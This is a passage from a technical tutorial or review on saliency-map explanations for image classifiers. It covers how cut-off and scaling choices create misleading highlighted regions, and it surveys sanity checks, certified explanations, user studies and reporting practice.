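All the regions above are sufficient under one fill, whether a constant value or blur, and they inherit its bias. Researchers in formal verification ask for more. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define an abductive explanation as a set of pixels $S$ that guarantees the class for every image $x'$ in a stated domain $\Omega(x)$ around the original:

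$$\text{for all }x'\in\Omega(x):\quad x'_S=x_S\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the class of }x'\text{ is }c.$$

Testing different fills for the hidden parts can refute the guarantee with a single counterexample, but it can't prove the guarantee, however many fills leave the class unchanged. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) sets a weaker requirement for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. The predicted class must stay the same with at least a chosen probability when random pieces of other shapes replace the hidden parts.

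| Claim | What the hidden part may contain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient under one fill | One specified fill | One run of the classifier |
| Sufficient with a stated probability | Random samples from a specified source | Many runs and a statistical bound |
| Abductive explanation | Anything in a specified domain | A mathematical proof |

Kelly and Chockler prove that their causal definition is equivalent to an abductive explanation, but only if it covers every possible setting of the hidden pixels. Their experiments fill the hidden pixels with a single constant value, so the regions they report aren't guaranteed to be abductive explanations.

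The program in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) works like backward selection. It releases a pixel if a verifier can prove that the class can't change when that pixel is left free, and keeps the pixel otherwise. The result again depends on the order of testing. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three inputs in which fixing the second and third together guarantees the class, and so does fixing the first alone. The pair is minimal, since neither member is enough by itself, but it isn't the smallest sufficient set.

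Changing two pixels together can change the prediction even when changing either one alone doesn't, so a program can't test each pixel separately and then remove all the harmless ones from the region. FAME instead uses bounds on the network's output to add up the most that a group of pixels could help any rival class. If the total is too small for a rival to overtake the predicted class, FAME removes the whole group at once. The bounds are cautious, so the final region may be larger than necessary, but the guarantee is sound. Exact verification becomes impractical for realistic networks. Using bounds, Boumazouza and colleagues present the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

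The domain of "every fill" is usually limited to images in which each hidden pixel stays within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its original value. Without that limit, the hidden 95% of a photograph could contain a large, clear bus, and hardly any classifier would still output "goldfinch". With it, the guarantee covers only small disturbances to an otherwise visible photograph. It doesn't imply that the region would keep its class against a black background, which is far outside the domain, and a region that keeps its class on black may fail the guarantee.

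The size of the region depends on $\epsilon$ much as it depends on the confidence level in the other searches. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the class may be guaranteed even with no pixels fixed, in which case the smallest region is empty. As $\epsilon$ grows, the proof has to cover a larger set of images, so the smallest region that guarantees the class either stays the same size or gets larger.

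## Which conclusions about a classifier can the cut-off produce by itself?

Captions under highlighted regions often contain claims about the classifier, such as "it ignores the background" or "it looks only at the head". The choice of cut-off or scaling alone can produce five common claims of this kind. Suppose classifiers A and B both label a photograph of a bird correctly. After division by the maximum, their maps have the following invented scores.

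| Part of the image | Share of the image | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Body | 15% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Neck | 2% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Background | 78% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The maps differ only on the body. The next table shows what a relative cut-off keeps.

| Cut-off | Region, A | Region, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Head (5%, one patch) | Head (5%, one patch) |
| 0.5 | Head (5%, one patch) | Head and body (20%, two patches) |
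| 0.4 | Head and body (20%, two patches) | Head and body (20%, two patches) |
| 0.2 | Head, neck and body (22%, one patch) | Head, neck and body (22%, one patch) |

Only the cut-off of 0.5 separates the two classifiers, because there a difference of 0.10 in saliency determines whether the whole body is highlighted.

### "It ignores the background"

None of these regions includes the background, yet the background holds 24% of the total saliency in A's map because it scores 0.05 over 78% of the image. In a plain CAM map, whose raw cells add up to the class score, the background would contribute about a quarter of that score. Min–max scaling would hide this contribution completely, since it sets the lowest score to zero. Adding up the raw saliency outside the region reveals it. A lower cut-off may also reveal it, as in the radar study *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns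 on sar images*, where lowering the cut-off brought background into the box.

Low saliency in the background still wouldn't prove that the classifier ignores it, because the map may be wrong. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses a more direct test based on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups and separates objects from backgrounds. Each object appears twice, at the same place and size, once on a background from its own group and once on a randomly chosen one. Any difference in the class score must come from the background. A second comparison, with the natural background removed, checks that the result doesn't depend on the particular replacement. If the score barely changes over many such pairs, it is sound to claim that the classifier ignores backgrounds of this kind.

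### "It looks only at the head"

At a cut-off of 0.5, A's region contains only the head. But the body holds 42% of A's saliency and the head only 31%, because the body has three times as many pixels. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 adds the body to the region.

Choe and colleagues give a real example using a photograph of a duck. CAM's map peaks sharply on the face, while the maps of networks trained with Hide-and-Seek or ACoL spread further over the body. At a high cut-off, the CAM network would look like a face detector. At each map's best cut-off, the boxes fit the duck about equally well.

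To support the claim that the classifier uses only the bird's head, a test should show that the class score holds when only the head is visible and drops when only the head is hidden. The result should hold for more than one bird and more than one way of filling in the hidden pixels.

### "It relies on two separate places"

B's region is one patch at a cut-off of 0.6, two at 0.5 and 0.4, and one again at 0.2, where the neck joins the head and body. Two patches appear only when the cut-off is above the neck's score and no higher than the body's. Plotting the number of patches against the cut-off shows how wide that range is. Post-processing can also lead to the opposite conclusion by removing a patch. At 0.5, keeping only the largest patch would leave B's body and drop its head, which has the highest score in the image. If a search program chose the region, the pattern may come from the search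 itself, as with the cluster that tie-breaking left along the bottom border.

"Relies on two places" is also ambiguous. Hiding each part alone and then both together shows which meaning applies, as these invented probabilities illustrate. In each case, the class has a probability of 0.01 when both parts are hidden.

| Head alone | Body alone | Both | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.90 | The head is enough, and the body adds almost nothing |
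| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.90 | The classifier needs both |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Either is enough |

The same two patches could appear on the map in all three cases. Most readers would probably take the caption to mean the second.

### "Model B attends more widely than model A"

At a cut-off of 0.5, B's region is four times as large as A's, but the body's share of the total saliency is only slightly higher for B (46%) than for A (42%). If both regions were instead set to cover 20% of the image, they would be identical. Scaling can create a similar contrast because a higher peak lowers every other scaled score, as happened with the outlier pixel.

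A map can also be wide because of how the network moves information internally. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applied the final layer of five ImageNet classifiers separately to each cell of the last grid to see which class scored highest there. The table gives the share of images in which the correct class scored highest in at least one cell outside the object's annotated box. The last column gives this share when Karjauv had covered the object.

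| Network | Type | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | Transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | Transformer | 90.3% | 37.9% |

When the object is visible, the transformers seem to find far more evidence in the background than ConvNeXt does. Covering the object removes most of this difference. Karjauv's explanation is that self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information, carries evidence about the object into background cells. A transformer's wide map may therefore partly show where information from the object ended up.

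A comparison of two models is more convincing if it tests them on altered images, because the result then doesn't depend on a cut-off. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares an ordinary classifier with a diffusion classifier, which chooses the class description that lets an image generator reconstruct the picture with the least error. With the background removed, the ordinary classifier reached 97.14% accuracy, about the same as on unaltered images, while the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell to 81.30%. The diffusion classifier was also more sensitive to every other background change the paper tested. Some of its drop in accuracy when the background was removed may come from the unfamiliar look of an object without a background.

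### "A small region means a confident or focused model"

None of the three kinds of cut-off depends on a map's overall strength, so the size of the highlighted region can't show that strength. The classifier already outputs its confidence as a probability.

The problem is worst when the raw scores are nearly equal. Suppose they run from 0.50 to 0.52. Min–max scaling stretches them to run from 0 to 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 then keeps every pixel with a raw score of at least 0.51. The result may be a small, bright patch, even though the highest score in the image is only 4% above the lowest. Dividing by the maximum instead would give the lowest-scoring pixel a score of 0.96, and the same cut-off would keep the whole image.

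This happens with real maps. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM maps for "dog" had random bright patches in the background when the picture showed a cat or an unrelated object. The maps also didn't get weaker as the network's confidence fell. Putting all the images on one intensity scale fixed both problems. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) also recommends using one scale for a whole set of maps, for example by dividing every score by the largest in the set. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps visual concepts, found that scaling each image separately substantially raised scores on images without the concept.

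Another remedy is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator of the min–max formula, as in *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022). With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the top pixel of the flat map gets 0.17, below a cut-off of 0.2, while the top pixel of a map with a range of 5 gets 0.98. The right $\varepsilon$ depends on the units of the raw scores, so its value should be reported too.

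One would need to show that a small region preserves the class's score before calling a classifier "focused". Comparing that region's size with another classifier's would also require using the same fill, confidence level and search method for both.

### A plausible region from an untrained network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained Inception v3's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output, and at each step recomputed the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. Guided Backpropagation's map hardly changed, and Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input still showed the bird's shape after several blocks had been randomised. Someone could still have drawn a convincing region around the bird from these maps, although the network could no longer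 recognise it. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed.

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. They memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shapes of handwritten digits.

Saliency maps can show the structure of an image even when the network is untrained. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the image shows through even when the gradients are random. Convolutional filters also respond differently at edges than in uniform areas, so some maps of an untrained network look like the output of an edge detector.

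*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) first reported that saliency maps from trained and random networks are similar. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced much of the similarity to the use of absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the two networks' Integrated Gradients maps fell to zero. They also found that the total of the scores approached zero as the network's weights were randomized, but each map was still stretched to run from black to full brightness. The later *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore reports correlations with and without signs, and confirms that the signed correlations collapse almost at once. The unsigned result still matters for displays that discard the signs, as Captum's does by default.

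Later work questioned the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise pass the test easily, because two noise maps are never alike. They also pointed out that a network with random upper layers still has trained lower ones. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake's surface, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. A map that fails the test is therefore suspect, but passing is only weak evidence that a map is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks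 necessary but not sufficient.

The result of a weight-randomisation test can depend on whether it compares whole maps or regions. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer with a built-in saliency map. After all the weights were randomised, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. But their top 10% regions overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores share a large constant part, which dominates the cosine. A test of a highlighted region should therefore compare regions at the cut-off used in the figure. The result also depends on which layers are randomised. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, randomising only the final classifier left a rank correlation of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which fell below 0.35 once earlier layers were also randomised.

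An easier control is to keep the weights and change the class being explained. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes. If a method highlights the same region for "junco" and "airliner", that region can't explain why the classifier chose "junco".

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, went further by controlling what the networks learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in the third none did. The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class.

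The saliency maps hardly reflected this difference. With all five methods tested, pixels under a watermark had about twice the average importance, whatever the network had learned. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues took absolute values and did not test Grad-CAM, so signed or coarser maps might reflect the difference better. But a highlighted region around a watermark is weak evidence that the classifier learned to use it.

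### Ducks, feet and water

A highlighted region can also look wrong when the map is correct. Choe and colleagues argue this with the example of a duck on a lake. Suppose a perfect map gives each patch the true probability that an image containing such a patch is labelled "duck". Ducks' feet are usually under water, so feet are rare in duck photographs, while water is common. The probabilities might be 0.95 for a head, 0.60 for water and 0.40 for feet.

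A cut-off of 0.7 keeps only the head. At 0.5, the region includes the head and the water, and at 0.3 it includes the feet as well. No cut-off gives the head and feet without the water. In general, a cut-off can outline the object exactly only if every kind of patch on the object is stronger evidence than every kind of patch around it:

$$\min_{m\,\in\,\text{object}}p(\text{duck}\mid m)\;>\;\max_{m\,\in\,\text{background}}p(\text{duck}\mid m).$$

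Rescaling the scores can't help if it preserves their order. Choe and colleagues suggest instead adding more photographs of ducks' feet and of water without ducks to the data. That would change the evidence available to the classifier, and therefore which map is correct.

A highlighted region that includes the lake and omits the duck's feet may accurately show what the classifier relied on, even though it would do badly on localisation. A map of random noise would also localise the duck badly. To tell the two apart, one can replace the water with grass and check whether the "duck" score falls more than it does after an equally large change elsewhere in the image.

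### When the background really matters

Highlighted background may be real evidence that the classifier uses, and a high cut-off can hide it. In a saliency map of a duck on a lake, for example, raising the cut-off to 0.7 can remove the lake and leave only the duck's head. Choosing the cut-off by how well the highlighted region fits the object hides such evidence systematically, because it treats all evidence outside the object's outline as error.

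Karjauv's figures suggest that useful background evidence is common. With the object masked, between a quarter and two fifths of the images still had a background cell in which the correct class ranked first. These figures need some caution because the networks have no "background" class and must assign every cell to some class. The mask can also change the result. Karjauv used an image generator to remove a garden spider from a picture, and the network classified the cells on the web as "spider web". Masking the same spot in the edited picture switched some of those cells to "garden spider", even though the spider was gone.

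A saliency map can miss a signal that the classifier relies on, whatever the cut-off. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably depended on planted signals. The explanations did not reliably reveal a signal that the user didn't already know about, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. They also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a planted signal when it didn't. Faint speckle in a map is also uncertain evidence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) averages it out to make maps easier to read, but acknowledges that it may reflect real features of the model.

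*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises looking for shortcuts one image at a time and proposes a quantitative audit based on saliency maps. An audit can show where to look, but an intervention is still needed to confirm that the classifier relies on a shortcut. In the watermark experiment, the evidence of reliance was that AUROC fell when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

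### Certified pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, deal with a different weakness. A change to an image too small for people to notice can alter its saliency map a great deal without changing the prediction. Their method guarantees that particular pixels stay in or out of the region:

1. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
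2. Compute a map for each copy and keep the top $K$% of its pixels.
3. Certify a pixel as important if the probability of its being kept is above $\tau$, and as unimportant if the probability of its being dropped is above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

The copies provide a statistical estimate of these probabilities, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It covers every change to the image smaller than

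$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With the default values $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. This is a limit on the whole image, namely the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows one value to change by 0.10, or all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image to change by about 0.0003 each, which is a fifteenth of one brightness step on a normal screen.

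Anani and colleagues tested 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, gave the best balance of certified pixels and correct location. Almost no pixels could be certified for Integrated Gradients computed at the input. Abstentions are useful because they expose regions where the pixel ranking is mostly noise, including regions from a nearly flat map whose pixel order changes from copy to copy.

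Even with a certificate, the user still chooses the cut-off, $K$. In a photograph of a fish, the certified region from relevance propagation marks the eye at 5% and the full fish at 50%. The conclusion that the classifier looks only at the eye would therefore be an artefact of the 5% cut-off, even though the region is certified. Anani and colleagues also overlay the regions for several values of $K$, which makes this mistake less likely.

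A stable region may also be uninformative. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. They had some of the highest certification rates but were no better than chance at finding the right picture among four. Deleting the pixels they marked still made the classifier's confidence fall steeply, probably because the grid-shaped holes disrupted the image. An edge detector or a map from an untrained network might also receive many certificates, since the procedure doesn't check what the classifier has learned.

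The guarantee also applies to the vote over noisy copies, which can differ from the map of the original image. A stricter guarantee requires more computation. At $\tau=0.95$, 100 copies were too few to certify any pixels.

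## How should a cut-off be chosen, shown and reported?

The best way to set and display a cut-off depends partly on how readers respond to the highlighted regions. Researchers have studied these responses in doctors, students and online participants.

### What ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested their clipped maps on five ophthalmologists, two of whom assessed each image. Each doctor first graded a photograph of a retina for diabetic retinopathy, then compared two displays side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their assessment. Both displays showed the same attributions, so any preference came from how they were displayed.

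On 87 images, the doctors compared a plain map with a clipped one, which gave full brightness to everything above the 95th percentile and removed everything below the 30th. They preferred the plain map by about 2 to 1, even though it missed important features more often. The clipped map more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant. In a second comparison, on 51 images, they preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about 2 to 1. The outlines also missed more features, and doctors cited a missed feature in 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect the cause is a clean-up step that deletes small specks before drawing the outlines. This is a serious fault for this disease because some of its signs are tiny spots.

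The experiment tested only one clipping setting, which Sundararajan and colleagues think was too aggressive, so its results aren't evidence against clipping in general. The doctors also didn't compare plain maps directly with outlines.

Preference also differs from diagnostic accuracy, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor may call a feature irrelevant because it is unrelated to the disease, even though the network uses it. For example, one clipped map highlighted a notch in the retinal photograph that is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned the notch as a clue because certain cameras photographed more of certain cases. Someone auditing the network would want to see the notch, even if a doctor making a diagnosis might want to hide it.

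*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 images. An earlier abstract from Google Research (2019), which counts nine ophthalmologists, gives the results for patients with retinopathy. The doctors graded 47.5% of these cases correctly without help, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with grades and maps. The margins of error are about 5.5 points, and the abstract reports that for most cases the maps gave no benefit beyond the grades. They helped mainly with poor images, uncertain predictions and signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. According to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, assistance lowered accuracy for patients without retinopathy. Since only one condition included maps, the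 study can't show whether the display doctors prefer also makes them more accurate.

### How the display changes a reader's judgement

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) compared binary masks, contour lines and heatmaps as ways to display a saliency map, assigning 30 of their 90 participants to each. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one photograph with its Grad-CAM map drawn at nine different settings and selected every version that captured the object well. The setting was the cut-off for masks, the lowest of five levels for contours, and the two ends of the colour scale for heatmaps. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used maps that fitted the object imperfectly.

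The type of display made little difference when the fit was very poor. As the fit improved, acceptance rose faster for contours and heatmaps than for masks. For every 0.1 increase in IoU, people accepted about 0.85 more of the nine contour versions and 0.80 more of the heatmaps, but only 0.44 more of the masks. Zhao and colleagues explain that readers can discount weakly highlighted areas in a heatmap or contour plot, but not in a mask, which gives every retained pixel the same weight.

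Readers also tolerated maps that were too large for the object better than maps that were too small, accepting 3.6 of nine versions in the first case and 2.4 in the second. These results come from lay readers judging how well maps from one saliency method fit an object, which doesn't measure whether they understood the classifier.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, came closer to measuring understanding. Their 166 participants, who had degrees in information or communication technology, saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six further images it would label correctly.

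| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guessing would get 50% of predictions wrong, so none of the groups did well. No group worked without maps, so it is unclear whether the maps helped at all. Readers who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy best, but trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Reader satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for choosing a display.

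The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of each method from the effect of how its maps were displayed. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's segments over a faint one, while Guided Backpropagation's lines had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues placed the original image above every map to reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that the overlay may have helped people read the Grad-CAM maps. Given what Zhao and colleagues found, a fair comparison of methods would use the same kind of display for all of them.

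### Finding an object

If the purpose is to locate a bird or a tumour, the developer should choose the cut-off that works best on separate annotated images and fix it before testing. Statheros and colleagues do this for CLARiTy, their chest X-ray system, using two cut-offs.

The two-level rule, known as hysteresis, works as follows:

1. Mark every pixel that reaches the low cut-off and group these pixels into connected patches.
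2. Mark the pixels that also reach the high cut-off.
3. Keep a whole patch if it contains enough of these high pixels (at least four in CLARiTy), and drop it otherwise.

In classifier A's map of a bird from the earlier example, the head scores 1.00, the body 0.45 and the neck that joins them 0.30. If a leaf in the corner scores 0.40, a single cut-off of 0.2 keeps the bird and the leaf, and a single cut-off of 0.6 keeps only the head. With 0.2 as the low cut-off and 0.6 as the high one, the rule keeps the whole bird and drops the leaf.

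This rule is useful for drawing a box around a bird, but it can mislead someone studying the classifier. It drops the leaf and keeps the neck, even though the leaf scores higher, because only the neck is connected to the head. The resulting region is not just the highest-ranked pixels, so no single point on the area curve describes it, and any test has to use the region itself.

CLARiTy's box-drawing step also has settings for blurring the map, placing the box between its inner and outer limits, and scaling the box. For each kind of finding, Statheros and colleagues tried 15,390 combinations on 442 annotated images, then tested the best one unchanged on 438 others. The table gives some of the fitted cut-offs for two versions of CLARiTy, which take images 224 and 512 pixels wide.

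| Finding | Low and high, 224 pixels | Low and high, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.05 and 0.40 | 0.05 and 0.70 |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 0.65 and 0.80 | 0.05 and 0.75 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.35 and 0.80 |
| Nodule | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.65 and 0.70 |

The low cut-off for infiltration falls from 0.65 to 0.05 between the two versions, so it is not a property of the disease. The data don't tightly determine it either. When Statheros and colleagues repeated the fitting on 500 resampled sets of annotated images, most repeats produced different settings, but average accuracy on the test images changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Many cut-offs can locate disease about equally well, and it would be a mistake to interpret the chosen one as the level at which the classifier starts to use a pixel.

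Fitting improved the boxes. With one box per finding, the smaller version reached an IoU of 0.5 on 26.1% of annotations, compared with 14.4% for the fixed levels from *ChestX-ray8* on the same maps. Without a limit on the number of boxes, the fixed levels reached this IoU equally often but drew 3.9 boxes per finding instead of 1.6. Statheros and colleagues did not compare their rule with a single fitted cut-off, so we can't tell how much the second cut-off contributed.

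The fitted values may also need to change with the data. On VinDr-CXR, a collection from hospitals in another country, refitting the box settings without changing the network or its maps raised the smaller version's accuracy from 18.9% to 25.1% at the same pass mark.

### Comparing, claiming support and exploring

A comparison of two classifiers or two saliency methods should use the same area for each map, so that a difference in scaling doesn't look like a difference in what the classifiers use. It is best to choose two or three areas in advance, because rankings by retained score can change between 10% and 20%. Matching areas hides any difference in how concentrated the maps are, so if that difference matters, the report should also give the share of total saliency inside the region. In the earlier bird example, the top 20% of the image holds 72% of the saliency for classifier A and 75%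 for classifier B, so the two maps are nearly equally concentrated. A score that doesn't depend on one cut-off is also suitable for comparing overlap with an annotated object.

An author who wants to claim that a region supports the predicted class should use the retained score to set the cut-off. This means choosing a short list of areas, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and a required score, then showing the smallest region that reaches this score with each chosen fill and clearly beats its controls. The author should choose the required score before seeing which region it selects, and state it in the caption because it determines the size of the region.

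When a reader is exploring a map and doesn't yet have a claim to test, several contours on one image can show a small peak and its wider surroundings together. Spacing the contours evenly by score, as Zhao and colleagues did, works poorly for maps with sharp spikes. In the fireboat map described earlier, even a contour at 20% of the maximum would leave out much of the attribution. Contours that enclose 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the image avoid this problem.

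A slider lets readers try the whole range of cut-offs. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people mock explanations of a bird classifier, including a heatmap with a slider that enlarged or shrank a mask. They also tested sliders with two other kinds of explanation, and across all three, 12 participants said the sliders made explanations less overwhelming. Some started with everything visible and removed detail, while others added it gradually. But participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with sliders than with static pictures. They had only about two minutes with each explanation, so longer use might give a different result.

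Another option is to keep the weaker scores faintly visible. Brain-imaging researchers face a similar problem because they often show only the areas where a statistical test passes a cut-off. *Go Figure* (2025) gives an example where reducing the number of people in the analysis made one highlighted area disappear and then reappear. The paper recommends outlining the areas that pass and showing the rest more faintly. With this display, the pictures varied much less with group size, although the areas above the cut-off changed just as before. On a saliency map, the same display would let readers see that a patch just below the cut-off has almost the same score as one just above it.

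### Can users have one simple picture?

A doctor screening hundreds of patients can't adjust a slider for each one, and most readers of a news article won't study four contours. Simpler displays may suit these readers better. In *SketchXplain* (2026), participants examining skin lesions for melanoma found saliency maps less helpful than displays made of lines. The ophthalmologists' preference for outlines is consistent with this.

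A fixed rule can produce a simple picture without anyone choosing a cut-off for each image. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a system for retinal photographs that computes Integrated Gradients only when the prediction is positive. It groups the attribution pixels with a clustering algorithm and draws a circle around each group, so doctors see a few circles. The paper gives the settings, including a maximum distance of 23 between neighbouring points and a minimum group size of four, so anyone checking the system can find out how it produced the circles.

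A disclosed cut-off rule can still be a bad one, so developers need to test it on the same kind of images that users will see. Simple shapes can also mislead users. *SketchXplain* used a program that turns pictures into a few strokes, and one participant thought a lesion might be asymmetric, a warning sign for melanoma, after seeing a line that cut it in half. A sharp outline from a saliency map could similarly look like the edge of a tumour.

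A short label reduces the risk. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend giving the class, its score and the sign of the attributions, and one of their examples also includes the display settings. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a good static view as the default where a slider is available, so that nobody needs the slider to get a useful picture. The more detailed tests can go in the system's documentation, as long as they cover the default view.

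### Choosing after looking

If an author tries several cut-offs and keeps the one whose region looks most sensible, that region is weak evidence for the author's expectations, because the author used them to select it. This is true even if the author honestly thought the other settings were just noisy.

This can make even a useless map look convincing. For example, the smooth bump with $\sigma=30$ at the centre of a 224 by 224 pixel image contains no information from any classifier. Suppose three photographs each have a round object at the centre, covering 5%, 10% and 20% of the image.

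| Object's share of image | IoU at a fixed cut-off of 0.41 | Cut-off chosen for this image | IoU at the chosen cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Choosing a separate cut-off for each image makes the bump outline all three objects perfectly. A reader who sees only the three outlines would probably conclude that the classifier had found the objects. With the fixed cut-off, the reader can see that the region stays the same size whatever the photograph contains. Real objects are less regular, but photographers often place them near the centre, so the same thing can happen to a lesser extent.

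Participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment tended to accept lower cut-offs when a map underestimated the object and higher ones when it overestimated it. This was reasonable, since their task was to pick the versions that fitted. Someone who sets the cut-off with a slider and expects the classifier to use the object would probably do the same, and the resulting picture would hide the mismatch between the map and the object. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that interactive explanations may encourage confirmation bias, since users can keep adjusting an explanation until it agrees with what they already believe.

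To avoid this, researchers should choose the rule on other images, write it down and apply it to every image in the figure, including those where the region looks odd. If the rule proves unsuitable, they should say so and show the original result beside the new one. They can use a cut-off found by exploring to form a hypothesis about the classifier, but they should test that hypothesis on new images.

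### What to report

Even when a cut-off is chosen in advance, a slightly different one may change the conclusion. Authors should therefore repeat the analysis over a range of cut-offs and report where the conclusion holds.

*Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) uses a related idea to find defects in images of computer chips. The method lowers the cut-off in small steps, counts the separate regions at each step, and uses the lowest cut-off in a range where the count stays nearly constant. This suits separating defects from a noisy background, but a stable number of regions doesn't guarantee a stable area. A single smooth bump in a saliency map gives one region at every cut-off, even as that region grows from a dot to most of the image. A paper should therefore report the range of cut-offs over which its particular claim holds.

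The table lists what a reader needs to reproduce and judge a highlighted region. The example uses classifier A's map of the bird, without the leaf, and the probabilities are invented. The control is the average for regions of the same area and similar shape, taken from maps of other images.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Map and class | Grad-CAM for "goldfinch", original probability 0.92 |
| Sign | Negative scores set to zero |
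| Scaling | Divided by the image's own maximum, no clipping |
| Cut-off | Relative, 0.20, chosen beforehand on other images |
| Patches | All kept, no box |
| Area kept | 22% of the image, holding 76% of the total saliency |
| Retained score, mean-colour fill | 0.84, control 0.12 |
| Retained score, blur fill | 0.89, control 0.31 |
| Conclusion | The highlighted part of the bird keeps the class at 0.80 or more without the background |
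| Range | Cut-offs from 0.06 to 0.45, tested in steps of 0.01 |

At a cut-off of 0.05, the region includes the background and the conclusion no longer applies. Above 0.30, the neck drops out, but the head and body still score 0.81 with the mean-colour fill. Above 0.45, only the head remains and the score falls to 0.30. Another claim about the same map would hold over a different range. For example, the claim that the region is one connected patch that excludes the background holds only from 0.06 to 0.30.

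Most of this fits in a caption: "Grad-CAM for 'goldfinch' (0.92), with negative scores set to zero, divided by the maximum and cut at 0.20, all patches kept (22% of the image). The retained score is 0.84 with a mean-colour fill (control 0.12) and 0.89 with a blur fill (control 0.31). It stays at or above 0.80 with both fills for cut-offs from 0.06 to 0.45."
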